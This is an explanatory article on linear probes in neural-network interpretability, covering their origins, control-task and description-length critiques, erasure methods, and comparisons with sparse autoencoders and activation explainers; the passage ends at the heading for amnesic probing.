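# How linear probes have held up against newer interpretability methods

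## What a linear probe is and what it is compared with

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a neural network's internal activations to detect some property of what the network is processing. Alain and Bengio (2016) gave the method its present form in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. Since 2024, linear probes have repeatedly matched or beaten tools that took far more work to build, but interpretability researchers disagree about what these results show.

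### Activations

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model computes a list of numbers for every token, called an activation and usually a few thousand numbers long. The next layer takes these activations as input. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compares activations to neural activity in the human brain, which is also hard to decode.

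A prompt of 50 tokens in a model with 40 layers yields 2,000 activations, so training a probe requires choosing among them. A common choice is the last token, because by then the model has processed everything before it. Another is the average over all tokens. An attention probe learns which tokens to weight, so it is not strictly linear in the activations. The choice of layer also matters. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) used the last token and chose layer 20 of Google's Gemma-2-9B because the baseline classifiers did best at that layer.

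### The plain linear probe

A plain linear probe turns an activation x into one number:

score = w · x + b

Here w is a list of weights, one for each entry of x, the dot means "multiply matching entries and add up the results", and b is a constant. If the score is above zero, the probe predicts that the property is present. Geometrically, w is a direction in activation space, and the score measures how far x lies along it.

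To find w and b, a researcher runs the model on labelled examples and records the activation for each. Logistic regression then converts each score into a probability, 1 / (1 + e^(−score)), and adjusts w and b until positive examples get high probabilities and negative ones get low probabilities. The model stays frozen. Alain and Bengio compared their probes to thermometers placed at many points in the network, because they measure it without altering it. They also noted that the training problem is convex, so the search cannot get stuck in a poor local solution. In practice, people add a small penalty on large weights to limit overfitting.

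A difference-of-means probe skips the optimisation. Its direction is the mean activation of the positive examples minus the mean of the negatives.

In an example with four activations of two numbers each, the positives are (2, 1) and (4, 1), with mean (3, 1). The negatives are (0, 1) and (2, −1), with mean (1, 0). The difference of means is (2, 1).

| Activation | Label | Score along (2, 1) | Score along (1, 1) |
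|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | positive | 5 | 3 |
| (4, 1) | positive | 9 | 5 |
| (0, 1) | negative | 1 | 1 |
| (2, −1) | negative | 3 | 1 |

The class means score 7 and 2 along (2, 1), and a threshold halfway between them, at 4.5, separates the classes. The last column uses (1, 1) because logistic regression with a very weak penalty would end up close to that direction, as the points nearest the boundary dominate its loss. Both directions separate these four points perfectly.

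Neither coordinate separates the positives from the negatives on its own. The usual measure of separation is the AUROC, the chance that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0. There are four positive-negative pairs here. On the first coordinate, the positives have values 2 and 4 and the negatives 0 and 2, so the positive is higher in three pairs and tied in one. A tie counts as half, so the AUROC is 3.5/4, or 0.875. On the second coordinate, the positive is higher in two pairs and tied in two, which gives 0.75. Along (2, 1), the positive is higher in all four pairs, so the AUROC is 1.0.

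AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it is convenient for comparing methods whose scores are on different scales. But it doesn't measure how well a particular threshold works. In the example, a threshold of 6 would miss the positive that scores 5, even though the AUROC is 1.0.

A larger classifier would often score higher than a weighted sum. The standard reason for using a weighted sum anyway, given in the LessWrong forum post *Linear vs non linear probes for interpretability*, is that the more expressive the probe, the weaker a positive result is as evidence about the original model. A flexible enough classifier can compute the property from other information in the activations. Even a linear probe is open to the correlational objection that the model may not use a property that can be read from its activations. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen,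 Internò and Klindt, 2026) also shows that linear probes can be accurate on a wide enough network even if it has learned nothing. In the paper's simulation, a linear probe could decode two hidden variables almost perfectly from an untrained network once the network was about 100 units wide.

### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

The best-known alternatives to the probe are based on a hypothesis about how networks store concepts. Elhage, Hume and colleagues proposed in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) that a network can store more concepts than an activation has dimensions by giving them directions that overlap a little. In one experiment, they trained a small network to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was rarely active,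 it stored more of them, in overlapping directions.

Superposition causes interference between concepts. If five directions are spread evenly around a circle, 72 degrees apart, a concept active at strength 1 also registers at about 0.31 along each neighbouring direction. While only one concept is active at a time, a threshold between 0.31 and 1 still works. But if the first and third concepts are active together, their sum points exactly along the second direction, with length 0.62. It therefore lies on the straight line between "nothing active" and "second concept alone", so no weighted sum with a threshold can flag it as containing the first concept without also flagging at least one of those two. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that, under superposition, a concept that a network represents linearly may not be linearly readable.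 Real activations have thousands of dimensions and far more room than a circle, so it takes experiments to find out how often this hurts an actual probe.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to undo superposition without labels. It is a second, small network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, who trained SAEs on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, used a common design. An encoder computes how active each dictionary entry i is:

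fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ · x + cᵢ)

ReLU replaces negative values with zero. A decoder then rebuilds the activation from the entries' directions dᵢ and a constant vector d₀:

x̂ = d₀ + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Training minimises, on average over a great many activations, the reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

The larger λ is, the fewer entries stay active. Another version drops the penalty and simply keeps the K largest values of fᵢ(x).

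An SAE feature is one entry of the dictionary together with its strength fᵢ(x). Apart from the ReLU, the encoder computes that strength with the same formula as a linear probe. But a probe learns its weights from labelled examples of one chosen concept, while an SAE learns them by being trained to compress everything in the activations.

Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. The unexplained variance, up to 35%, could contain a good deal of information that a probe on the raw activations can use but a classifier on SAE features cannot. In the largest SAE, roughly 65% of the features were never active in a sample of ten million tokens.

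An SAE probe is a classifier trained on SAE features instead of raw activations. Kantamneni and colleagues passed the training activations through the SAE's encoder and kept the k features with the largest absolute difference in mean activation between positive and negative examples. They then ran logistic regression on only those k features. They used k = 16 for probes that a person could inspect and k = 128 for performance, with dictionaries of up to a million entries. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) instead selects 1, 20 or 100 features by their mutual information with the label.

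The four-point example shows the effect of k. Suppose the dictionary's only two features were the two coordinates, and the ReLU set the −1 to 0. The gap between class means is 2 for the first feature and 0.5 for the second, so a one-feature SAE probe would use the first and reach an AUROC of 0.875. With both features, it would reach 1.0. An SAE probe's performance therefore depends on whether the dictionary represents the concept with one feature or spreads it over many.

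### Activation explainers and steering

An activation explainer is a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) trains one to answer questions about them. The oracle's prompt contains placeholder tokens followed by a question, such as whether a sentiment is positive. At each placeholder, an activation from the model under study is rescaled to the size of the oracle's own activation and added to it. The oracle learns from about a million examples, which include questions about hidden instructions, yes-or-no classification tasks, and guessing the text just before or after the activation. Training took 10 GPU-hours for a model with 8 billion parameters and 90 for one with 70 billion.

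In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) avoided using questions with known answers. They trained one model to turn an activation into text and a second to rebuild the activation from that text alone. The training signal is the squared error of the rebuilt activation. This is much like training an SAE, except that a paragraph of English replaces the list of active features. The reconstructions explain 60 to 80% of the variance. The texts also contain false details. For example, an explanation of an activation from a passage about a historical dynasty may name a king the passage never mentions.

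Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector v to its activations while it runs:

x → x + αv

The number α sets the steering strength. The vector can be a difference of means, a probe's weights or an SAE feature's decoder direction, so these methods can be compared on steering as well as detection. Steering is also relevant to the correlational objection, because a direction that changes the output when added has at least some causal effect. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took an explanation of an activation from the middle of a rhyming couplet, replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" and made matching changes throughout. They then steered with the difference between the activations rebuilt from the original and edited explanations. This stopped Claude Opus 4.6 from using the rabbit rhyme in about half of the attempts.

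### Labels and shifted data

To train a linear probe, someone must first choose a concept and collect labeled examples of it, whereas an SAE is trained without labels or a preselected concept. SAE probes fall in between, because labels are used only after the SAE's dictionary has been trained.

This makes some comparisons nearly useless for judging SAEs. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) generates artificial activations from concepts that its creators control, so the right answers are known. Logistic-regression probes for the 4,096 most frequent concepts reached an average F1 of 0.974, and the best SAE reached about 0.88. F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of real cases detected, and 1.0 is perfect. The probes could be expected to score higher because they had trained on the correct answers for exactly those concepts, while the SAE had seen none of those answers.

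Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, made this argument in 2025 and tried out-of-distribution tests, where the test data differ in kind from the training data, as a fairer comparison. They reasoned that a probe on thousands of raw numbers can pick up accidental regularities in its training set, whereas a classifier restricted to a few meaningful features should be less likely to. Kantamneni and colleagues also ran such tests, for example by training classifiers on historical figures and testing them on cartoon characters.

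The four points show why such tests can separate methods that ordinary tests cannot. The directions (2, 1) and (1, 1) both have an AUROC of 1.0 on the original data. A new negative example at (4, −1) scores 7 along (2, 1), above one of the positives, which lowers the AUROC to 0.83. Along (1, 1) it scores 3, level with that positive, and the AUROC is 0.92. If the new negative were at (0, 4) instead, the order would reverse, with an AUROC of 1.0 for (2, 1) and 0.83 for (1, 1). The training data doesn't determine which kind of example will appear, so one shifted test set is weak evidence about a method in general.

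### Two readings of the record

On one reading, probes are a lasting base for later tools. Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, told the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2025 that he had become "a big convert to probes". His team's later essay, *A pragmatic vision for interpretability*, recommends trying simple methods such as probing first, but still includes SAEs as a tool for unsupervised discovery. If this reading is right, newer tools should find concepts that people then label and probe for, probes should keep working as models change, and the newer tools should themselves borrow from probing. At least one does, since Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles using seven adapted classification datasets, the same kind of data used to train probes. Evidence that probes succeed mainly through quirks of their training sets would count heavily against this reading.

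The other reading is that the later tools added little. Smith and colleagues partly supported this view when they speculated that the field had over-invested in SAEs, though they expected SAEs to remain useful in places. The view would gain support if the tools did worse than linear probes on shifted data or with scarce or noisy labels, where their rationale predicts they should do better. It would also gain support if a tool's gains disappeared against a stronger baseline, or if the tool worked no better than a scrambled version of itself. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports something close to this last result, with three simple baselines that match fully trained SAEs.

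A probe could beat an SAE at detecting a labelled concept, on data like the probe's training data, whether or not the newer methods have added something substantial. Finding concepts that nobody has labelled is a better test, and *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) argues that discovery is what SAEs are for. If SAEs or explainers reliably find such concepts where simpler methods fail, they have added something substantial, even if probes are better at detection. The case that they added little would be much stronger if reading transcripts or clustering the data turned up the same concepts.

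## How probing began, 2016 to 2018

Alain and Bengio wanted to know what each layer of a deep network contributes, rather than to detect anything in particular. A network's overall error is easy to track during training, but it doesn't show much about which layers are useful.

### Information and accessibility

An obvious way to compare layers is to ask how much information each one holds about the correct answer. Alain and Bengio showed why that doesn't work. Let Y be the correct label, X the input, and A₁ to A_K the activations of successive layers, where the network computes each layer only from the one before. The conditional entropy H(Y | A) is the uncertainty about Y that remains for someone who knows A. Then:

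H(Y | X) ≤ H(Y | A₁) ≤ H(Y | A₂) ≤ … ≤ H(Y | A_K)

A layer can lose information about the label but can't add any, because its activations are computed entirely from the previous layer's. If layers were judged only by how much of this information they hold, no layer of an image classifier would improve on the raw pixels, and deep networks would be pointless. The paper illustrates the problem with a photograph of a lion and a hex dump of the picture (its data printed as characters). The hex dump holds more information, but only the photograph would let a person recognize the lion in time to react.

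A small example shows what a layer can do without adding information. There are two inputs, each 0 or 1, with all four combinations equally likely, and the label is positive when exactly one input is 1. No weighted sum of the inputs with a threshold gets all four cases right. A layer then computes h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1).

| Input (x₁, x₂) | Label | Layer (h₁, h₂) | h₁ − 2h₂ |
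|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | negative | (0, 0) | 0 |
| (0, 1) | positive | (1, 0) | 1 |
| (1, 0) | positive | (1, 0) | 1 |
| (1, 1) | negative | (2, 1) | 0 |

The layer has reduced the information about the input from two bits to 1.5, because (0, 1) and (1, 0) have the same representation after it. But a weighted sum with a threshold at 0.5 now gives the correct label every time.

Alain and Bengio measured how well the best possible linear classifier does on a layer's activations. This measures how accessible the label is, not how much information about it exists. They chose a linear classifier because the last step of an image classifier is itself one, and they saw all the earlier layers as getting the data into a shape that it can handle. Several people had suggested multi-layer probes, but Alain and Bengio thought these were premature, partly because the training problem would no longer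 be convex.

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) later formalized this distinction with a measure of information that depends on which predictors are allowed. Encrypted messages can contain much classical information about an opponent's plans, but someone with limited computing power can't use it. Decrypting the messages creates usable information, even though it adds no classical information. In the example above, logistic regression on the raw inputs can't do better than assigning every case a probability of 50%, so the inputs hold 0 usable bits about the label, while the layer holds 1.

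The inequality applies to whole layers, not to individual tokens. A language model moves information between tokens, so the activation at the last token can gain information from one layer to the next. If a probe on that token becomes more accurate in later layers, the information may have become easier to read, or it may have just arrived from other tokens.

### A probe at every layer

Alain and Bengio attached a separate classifier, or probe, to each layer of a network. Each probe computed softmax(Wh + b), where h is the layer's activations. This is logistic regression for more than two classes. Each probe learned to predict the same label as the network.

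They also had to keep the probes from changing the network. Training sends gradients, which specify how each weight should change to reduce the error, backward through the layers. If a probe's gradients reached the layer below, they would train that layer to be more readable, and the probe would be measuring its own effect. So the authors blocked the gradients where each probe joins the network. Their diagrams mark this point with the symbol for a diode, an electrical part that lets current through in only one direction.

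A probe can also help train a network if its errors are allowed to change the network's weights. Google's Inception image classifiers had classifiers of this kind, called "auxiliary heads", partway up the network. Alain and Bengio built a 128-layer network that could not be trained in the ordinary way, then made it trainable by adding a classifier every 16 layers and counting the classifiers' errors towards training.

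Alain and Bengio also probed networks before any training. In one test, they fed a 32-layer network with random weights artificial data that a linear classifier could separate perfectly. Probe error rose from about zero at the input towards 50%, or chance, as the layers scrambled the data. But in a small untrained network for recognising handwritten digits, the random layers reduced probe error from 8% to 2%, because the raw digits were not in an ideal form for a linear classifier and even random nonlinear features helped. A good probe score is therefore hard to interpret unless someone has also probed an untrained copy of the network.

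### Inception v3 and ResNet-50

The first version of the paper covered only toy models. An Inception model had been trained for two to three weeks and saved every hour, but training about 20 probes for every saved copy proved impossible. A later version added Inception v3 and ResNet-50, which both sort photographs into 1,000 classes.

Computing constraints shaped both experiments. With ResNet-50, the authors could get about 100 training examples per second by running the network, or 6,000 by reading saved activations from disk. Some layers of Inception v3 have too many numbers for a practical probe, with 426,320 in the largest, so the authors gave each probe 1,000 chosen at random. That is a quarter of the numbers in a layer with 4,000, but about 0.2% of those in the largest layer. The authors acknowledged that this gave some layers an unfair advantage and said they had found no simple fair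 solution.

On ResNet-50, the probes' error fell from 0.99 at the start of the network to 0.31 at the end. On Inception v3, after two weeks of training, it fell at almost every layer. Alain and Bengio concluded that linear separability increases steadily with depth. They found this interesting because training directly requires linear separability only at the last layer.

Linear classifiers do not always perform better on later layers. *From Pixels to Sentiment* (2016) applied them to each layer of a network that judges the sentiment of images, and two of the later layers did worse than the one before them. *Layer by Layer* (2025) found that in language models, some intermediate layer beat the last one in nearly every task, by 2% to 16% on average, and that the best layer was often around the middle.

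The difference probably comes from the choice of label. Alain and Bengio probed for exactly what their networks had learned to output, so it makes sense that the last layers did best. A language model's last layers have to help predict the next token, and there is no particular reason for a sentence's sentiment or truth to be most readable there.

### Diagnosing a network that ignored half its layers

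The best demonstration of what probes were for used another 128-layer network trained on handwritten digits. The authors estimated that training such networks started to break down at a depth of about 64 layers. This time they added a skip connection, which fed the raw input directly into layer 64 as well as layer 1. They expected the second half to learn first, and wondered if the first half would then become useful too.

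The skip connection made the network trainable, so the training error alone suggested success. The probes showed that layers 1 to 63 stayed useless to a linear classifier however long the network trained. Probe error dropped only where the skip connection brought the raw input back in. The weights in those layers weren't zero, so inspecting them would not have made the problem obvious.

The probes showed only that the label was not linearly readable in those layers. A network that stored it there in some nonlinear form could have produced the same result. The paper's interpretation is much more plausible here, because a stack of this depth was already known to be hard to train and the network had an easy way around those layers.

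### Earlier uses

Linear classifiers on activations and comparisons between layers both predate 2016. Neuroscientists had long trained "decoders" to predict what an animal or person was seeing from the activity of neurons, and *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) cites work going back to 1994. They had a biological reason to prefer linear decoders, since a downstream neuron could plausibly compute something like a weighted sum. They also used the reverse method, which predicts neural activity from a property of what was seen. *Probing artificial neural networks* (2021) explains that a decoder shows whether a property is predictable and ignores all other variation, while the reverse method shows how much of the activity the property accounts for. A probe can therefore predict a property almost perfectly even if that property accounts for very little of the activation.

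In machine learning, *Kernel Analysis of Deep Networks* (Montavon, Braun and Müller, 2011) had measured how well successive layers fit the learning problem and found that the fit improved steadily. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) came even closer to the later method. It trained linear classifiers on different layers of an image network and tested them on photographs from another source. Accuracy rose from 44.8% at the first layer to 86.2% at the fifth, and was about the same at the seventh. Alain and Bengio contributed the name "probe", the practice of following every layer during training without affecting the training, and the argument about information.

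### Probing sentence embeddings

Language researchers were developing the same idea independently. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) traces it to two papers from 2015 that trained classifiers on word vectors to predict grammatical and semantic properties. By 2016 the focus had moved to sentence embeddings, single vectors that represent whole sentences. People compared these mainly by how well they worked in applications such as sentiment classification, which showed little about what information the vectors contained.

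Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016), in *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, tested whether sentence embeddings encode sentence length, the words present and their order. Their probe was a small network with one hidden layer, so it was not linear. In the word-order task, it received a sentence embedding and the vectors of two words from the sentence, and had to predict which word came first, which guessing would get right 50% of the time.

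They compared two main kinds of embedding. One came from an LSTM, a network that reads words in sequence, trained to compress a sentence into a vector and then reproduce the sentence from it. The other was the average of the sentence's word vectors. With 1,000 dimensions, the probe got the word order right 91% of the time using the LSTM embeddings and 70% of the time using the averages. The second result is surprising because word order doesn't affect an average.

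To find out why, Adi and colleagues removed the sentence embedding and trained the probe on the two word vectors alone. Accuracy fell by only about three points from the result with averaged embeddings, so the probe had mostly learned which words tend to come before others in English. Accuracy dropped much further from the result with LSTM embeddings, so those did contain information about order. When the researchers shuffled the words in every sentence, accuracy with the averaged embeddings fell to chance, as expected. Without these checks, the 70% accuracy would have looked like evidence that averaged embeddings preserve word order.

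On the length task, a probe given averaged word vectors surprisingly picked the right one of eight length ranges 45% to 65% of the time, compared with 20% for always choosing the most common range. It could do this because longer sentences have averages with smaller magnitudes. If word vectors point in roughly random directions, they partly cancel out, and the magnitude of the average of n vectors shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

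In *What you can cram into a single \$&!#\* vector*, Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) expanded this approach to ten tasks, each with 100,000 training sentences and 10,000 test sentences. In the tense task, the verbs that carried the answer were different in the training and test data, so a probe couldn't just memorise them. They used a small nonlinear network as the probe for their main results and repeated the tests with logistic regression. The table gives accuracy in percent for five tasks. The encoder is an LSTM that reads in both directions, and "trained" means trained to translate English into French.

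| Task | Commonest answer | Average of word vectors, linear probe | Untrained encoder, linear probe | Trained encoder, linear probe | Trained encoder, nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense of the main verb | 50.0 | 87.8 | 88.7 | 87.8 | 89.5 |
| Singular or plural subject | 50.0 | 81.9 | 84.6 | 88.1 | 90.3 |
| Sequence of main phrases | 5.0 | 63.1 | 68.8 | 80.5 | 81.9 |
| Depth of the grammatical tree | 17.9 | 32.3 | 43.1 | 45.7 | 51.7 |
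| Whether one word has been replaced | 50.0 | 50.3 | 73.0 | 69.9 | 73.2 |

In 2018, Conneau and colleagues found that linear probes came close to nonlinear ones on most tasks, and they took this to mean that a linear readout can extract most of the properties. The linear probes trailed by more than three points on tree depth, replaced words and swapped clauses, the three tasks that the researchers thought needed the most subtle linguistic knowledge.

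The untrained encoder gives more reason to doubt that a high score is evidence of learning. Its weights were random, although it received ready-made word vectors as input. It still matched the trained encoder on tense, where even the plain average did well. English sentences tend to repeat a tense, and in 95.2% of the test sentences the main verb's tense was also the most common in the sentence. Training made a large difference in only one row of the table, the sequence of main phrases.

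The most useful encoders also weren't always the easiest to probe. Those trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it did best in applications. But on the two-way LSTM trained this way, the nonlinear probe classified subjects as singular or plural with only 80.7% accuracy, compared with 90.3% on the translation encoder.

### What the authors claimed

Alain and Bengio proposed probes for understanding and diagnosing networks, and hoped they would help network designers. They did not propose using probes as detectors in deployed systems, which would have been pointless in their experiments because each probe was trained to predict the same label as the network. They also didn't claim that a probe reveals how a network reasons. They wondered what would happen if someone trained a model to make its layers less useful to linear classifiers, but left that experiment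 to others.

Conneau and colleagues inferred from a successful tense probe that the encoder stores "readable tense information". Adi and colleagues were more willing to draw conclusions from failure. They assumed that if they couldn't train a classifier to predict a property, the embedding did not encode it, or at least not usefully. That qualification matters because a failed probe may only mean that the information is in a form this kind of classifier can't detect.

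None of these experiments tested whether a network uses the information a probe finds. According to Belinkov, early researchers largely assumed that it does, and some argued that linear probes in particular reveal the features a network uses. Critics soon challenged this assumption, and from 2019 they also used control tasks with random labels to check how much a probe could memorise.

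## The objection that probes find correlation, 2018 to 2022

A probe that labels words by part of speech with 97% accuracy could still reveal little about the network, for two reasons. The probe may have learned the labelling from its own training examples, using the activations mainly to identify each word. Or the activations may contain the part of speech without the network using it. Better controls can help with the first problem, but improving the probe can't resolve the second, which is the correlational objection.

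### Control tasks

In 2018, Zhang and Bowman found that probes could tag parts of speech almost as accurately on an untrained LSTM as on trained ones. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much of such a score could come from memorisation. They kept the words and activations but replaced the true labels with random ones. In their control task, each distinct word in the vocabulary gets one of 45 tags at random. If "dog" happens to get "adverb", every occurrence of "dog" counts as an adverb, whatever the sentence. The network can't have learned these labels, so a probe can only get them right by recognising each word and remembering its tag. Then:

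selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Hewitt and Liang used about 40,000 sentences to train probes on ELMo, a 2018 language model built from LSTM layers. The table gives results in percent for ELMo's first LSTM layer.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
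| Linear, squeezed through 10 numbers | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large multilayer probe beat the linear one by 0.1 points on the real tags and by 21.6 on the random ones, so its advantage on the real tags may come from memorisation. But the linear probe also learned 71% of the random tags, which is high for a supposedly simple tool. Shrinking either probe made it more selective with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, was the most popular safeguard at the time, but it didn't reliably help.

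Low selectivity doesn't prove that extra accuracy is spurious. On the harder task of finding which word each word depends on grammatically, a multilayer probe scored 92.3% and the nearest equivalent of a linear probe scored 89.0%. The multilayer probe scored slightly higher on the control task, so its selectivity was negative. Hewitt and Liang nevertheless thought that some information about grammatical trees was probably there in a form that the simpler probe couldn't extract.

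Hewitt and Liang also questioned the common practice of comparing layers by probe accuracy. The linear probe scored 97.2% on ELMo's first LSTM layer and 96.6% on its second, but its selectivity was 26.0 on the first and 31.4 on the second. The higher accuracy on the first layer may not mean that it represents parts of speech better. That layer is closer to the input, which may make it easier for a probe to identify the word and guess its usual part of speech. Alain and Bengio had compared probes to thermometers, but Hewitt and Liang preferred to compare them to "craftspeople", whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials.

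*Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that control-task accuracy fell substantially for all three probing methods when they ran on a randomly initialised model. Control-task accuracy, and with it selectivity, therefore depends on how easily the probe can identify each word from the activations, as well as on the probe's capacity to memorise.

### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed measuring how much effort a probe needs to reach its accuracy. They imagined two people who both have the activations. Only one has the labels, and must send them to the other in as few bits as possible. If a probe gives the correct label probability p, the sender can transmit that label in −log₂ p bits. The receiver also needs the probe, so the total includes the bits needed to describe it.

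One way to include that cost is to send the labels in blocks. The sender transmits the first 0.1% without compression. Both people train identical probes on those labels, use them to encode the next block, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue, roughly doubling the data each time. With K possible labels and t₁ examples in the first block, the total length is:

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i + 1 | their activations)

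Here pᵢ is the probe trained on the first i blocks. Suppose 1,000 yes-or-no labels are split into blocks of 100, 400 and 500. The first block takes 100 bits to encode. If the probe has learned the task by then and gives each later label a probability of 0.9, the other 900 labels take about 0.15 bits each, for a total of 237 bits. A probe that learns nothing until it has seen 500 examples needs 1 bit for each of those, for a total of 576 bits. The second total is higher because that probe needed more data to reach the same performance.

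Voita and Titov's other version directly counts the bits needed to encode the probe's weights, and weights that need more precision take more bits. The table gives lengths in thousands of bits for the block method, applied to ELMo with a probe with two hidden layers.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Length, real tags | Length, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
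| First LSTM layer | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| Second LSTM layer | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

On the word vectors, which contain no context, the probe predicted random tags more accurately than real ones. The description length still distinguished the tasks, because the random tags took about 75% more bits to encode. It was also more stable than accuracy, since changing the random seed could reverse the ranking of the two LSTM layers by accuracy but not by description length.

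Description length also separated trained networks from untrained ones more clearly than accuracy did. In another part-of-speech test, accuracy was 97.8% for the trained first layer and 95.7% for a randomly initialised one, while the description lengths were 192 and 294. The two methods of counting bits usually agreed, but on the task of deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing, the trained second layer scored slightly worse than the random one by one method and clearly better by the other.

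### The case for bigger probes

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected the preference for simple probes. If the aim is to find out how much information the activations R contain about a tag T, they argued, the quantity to estimate is the mutual information I(T; R), and any probe gives a lower bound on it:

I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − (the probe's average loss in bits)

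H(T) is the uncertainty about the tag before seeing the activation. A probe's expected loss can't be lower than the uncertainty that remains after seeing it, so a better probe gives a tighter bound. On this view, a researcher should use the best probe available, however complex, and the choice between "the representation encodes it" and "the probe learned it" is a "false dichotomy". Another objection was that the ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table, so choosing probes for selectivity favours ones that are bad at memorising, even though knowing a language involves a lot of memorisation.

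The argument has a consequence that researchers who use probes would not want. BERT, a 2018 language model from Google that predicts hidden words from the text on both sides, almost certainly gives different activations to different sentences. In principle, someone could recover a sentence from its activations, so the activations contain exactly as much information about its grammar as the sentence does. Pimentel and colleagues accepted this and concluded that researchers should study how easy information is to extract. Alain and Bengio had argued something close to this from a similar inequality.

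Their own results illustrate the problem. They compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector regardless of context, and proposed such comparisons as a replacement for control tasks. On parts of speech, BERT did better in only five of eleven languages. In Turkish, its estimated information was 0.13 bits lower than fastText's. The actual information can't be lower, because BERT's activations reveal the word as well as its context. Even with these powerful probes, the estimates reflected what the probes could learn from limited data. Belinkov reports that *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) found the two kinds of control almost equivalent.

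Pimentel and colleagues are right that a weak probe is a poor estimator of total information, but people rarely want to know the total information in a network. *Pareto Probing* (2020) suggests, as a compromise, reporting the trade-off between accuracy and complexity over a range of probes, because either number alone is easy to game. For someone who only wants a detector, it hardly matters whether the probe or the network computed the answer, as long as the detector does well on new data.

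### Properties that a network doesn't need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested the correlational objection by probing for a property that was useless for the task the model was trained on. They trained sentence encoders to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. One version of the training data included only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense never varied and could not help with the task. They then trained probes to tell past from present tense in other sentences, and compared the results with those for encoders trained on the same number of ordinary pairs.

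With a bidirectional LSTM whose outputs were averaged, the probe for tense scored 82.8% when tense was useless for the model's task and 82.9% when it was useful. Two similar tests, one on whether the subject was singular and one on whether the object was, also gave differences of less than a percentage point. The probes had a hidden layer, but the test data used different verbs and nouns from the training data, so memorising words can't explain the scores.

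Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors that the encoders started with. In a related comparison, starting from random vectors reduced tense accuracy from 82.5% to 61.4%. This was still better than guessing, and accuracy still depended little on whether tense had been useful. The automatic tense labels matched the standard ones only 89% of the time, so some mixed pairs probably got through the filtering.

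An artificial task avoids that problem. The researchers trained a network to judge whether two strings of letters start with the same letter, and inserted a "c" at random into half the strings. The "c" was irrelevant to the answer, but a probe could still detect it well above chance. Networks with smaller activations retained less of this information. A network with spare capacity may keep information simply because nothing in training removes it.

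### Erasing a property

A more direct test is to remove a property from the activations and see whether the network gets worse at its job. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, supplied a way to do the removal, called iterative nullspace projection. They developed it mainly for fairness, to stop classifiers from using attributes such as gender. For a yes-or-no property, it works as follows:

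1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property, which gives a direction w.
2. Subtract each activation's component along w, so that x becomes x − (w · x / ‖w‖²) w. The classifier now gives every activation the same score.
3. Train a new classifier on what remains and subtract its direction too. Repeat until no new classifier does better than always guessing the commonest label.

The four activations from the first section show why one round may not be enough. The positives were (2, 1) and (4, 1), and the negatives were (0, 1) and (2, −1). The direction (1, 1) separated them perfectly. Removing each point's component along that direction turns the positives into (0.5, −0.5) and (1.5, −1.5) and the negatives into (−0.5, 0.5) and (1.5, −1.5). On the first coordinate, the positives still average 1.0 and the negatives 0.5, a difference that a second classifier can use. Removing the second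 classifier's direction leaves all four points at zero, which erases all other information along with the property. Real activations have far more dimensions, but every round removes at least one.

Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds of a method for removing the difference between male- and female-associated words from word vectors. A linear classifier's accuracy at telling the two groups apart fell from 100% to 49.3%. A classifier with one hidden layer still reached 85.0%, so the method had removed only the gender information that a linear classifier could use.

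### Amnesic probing

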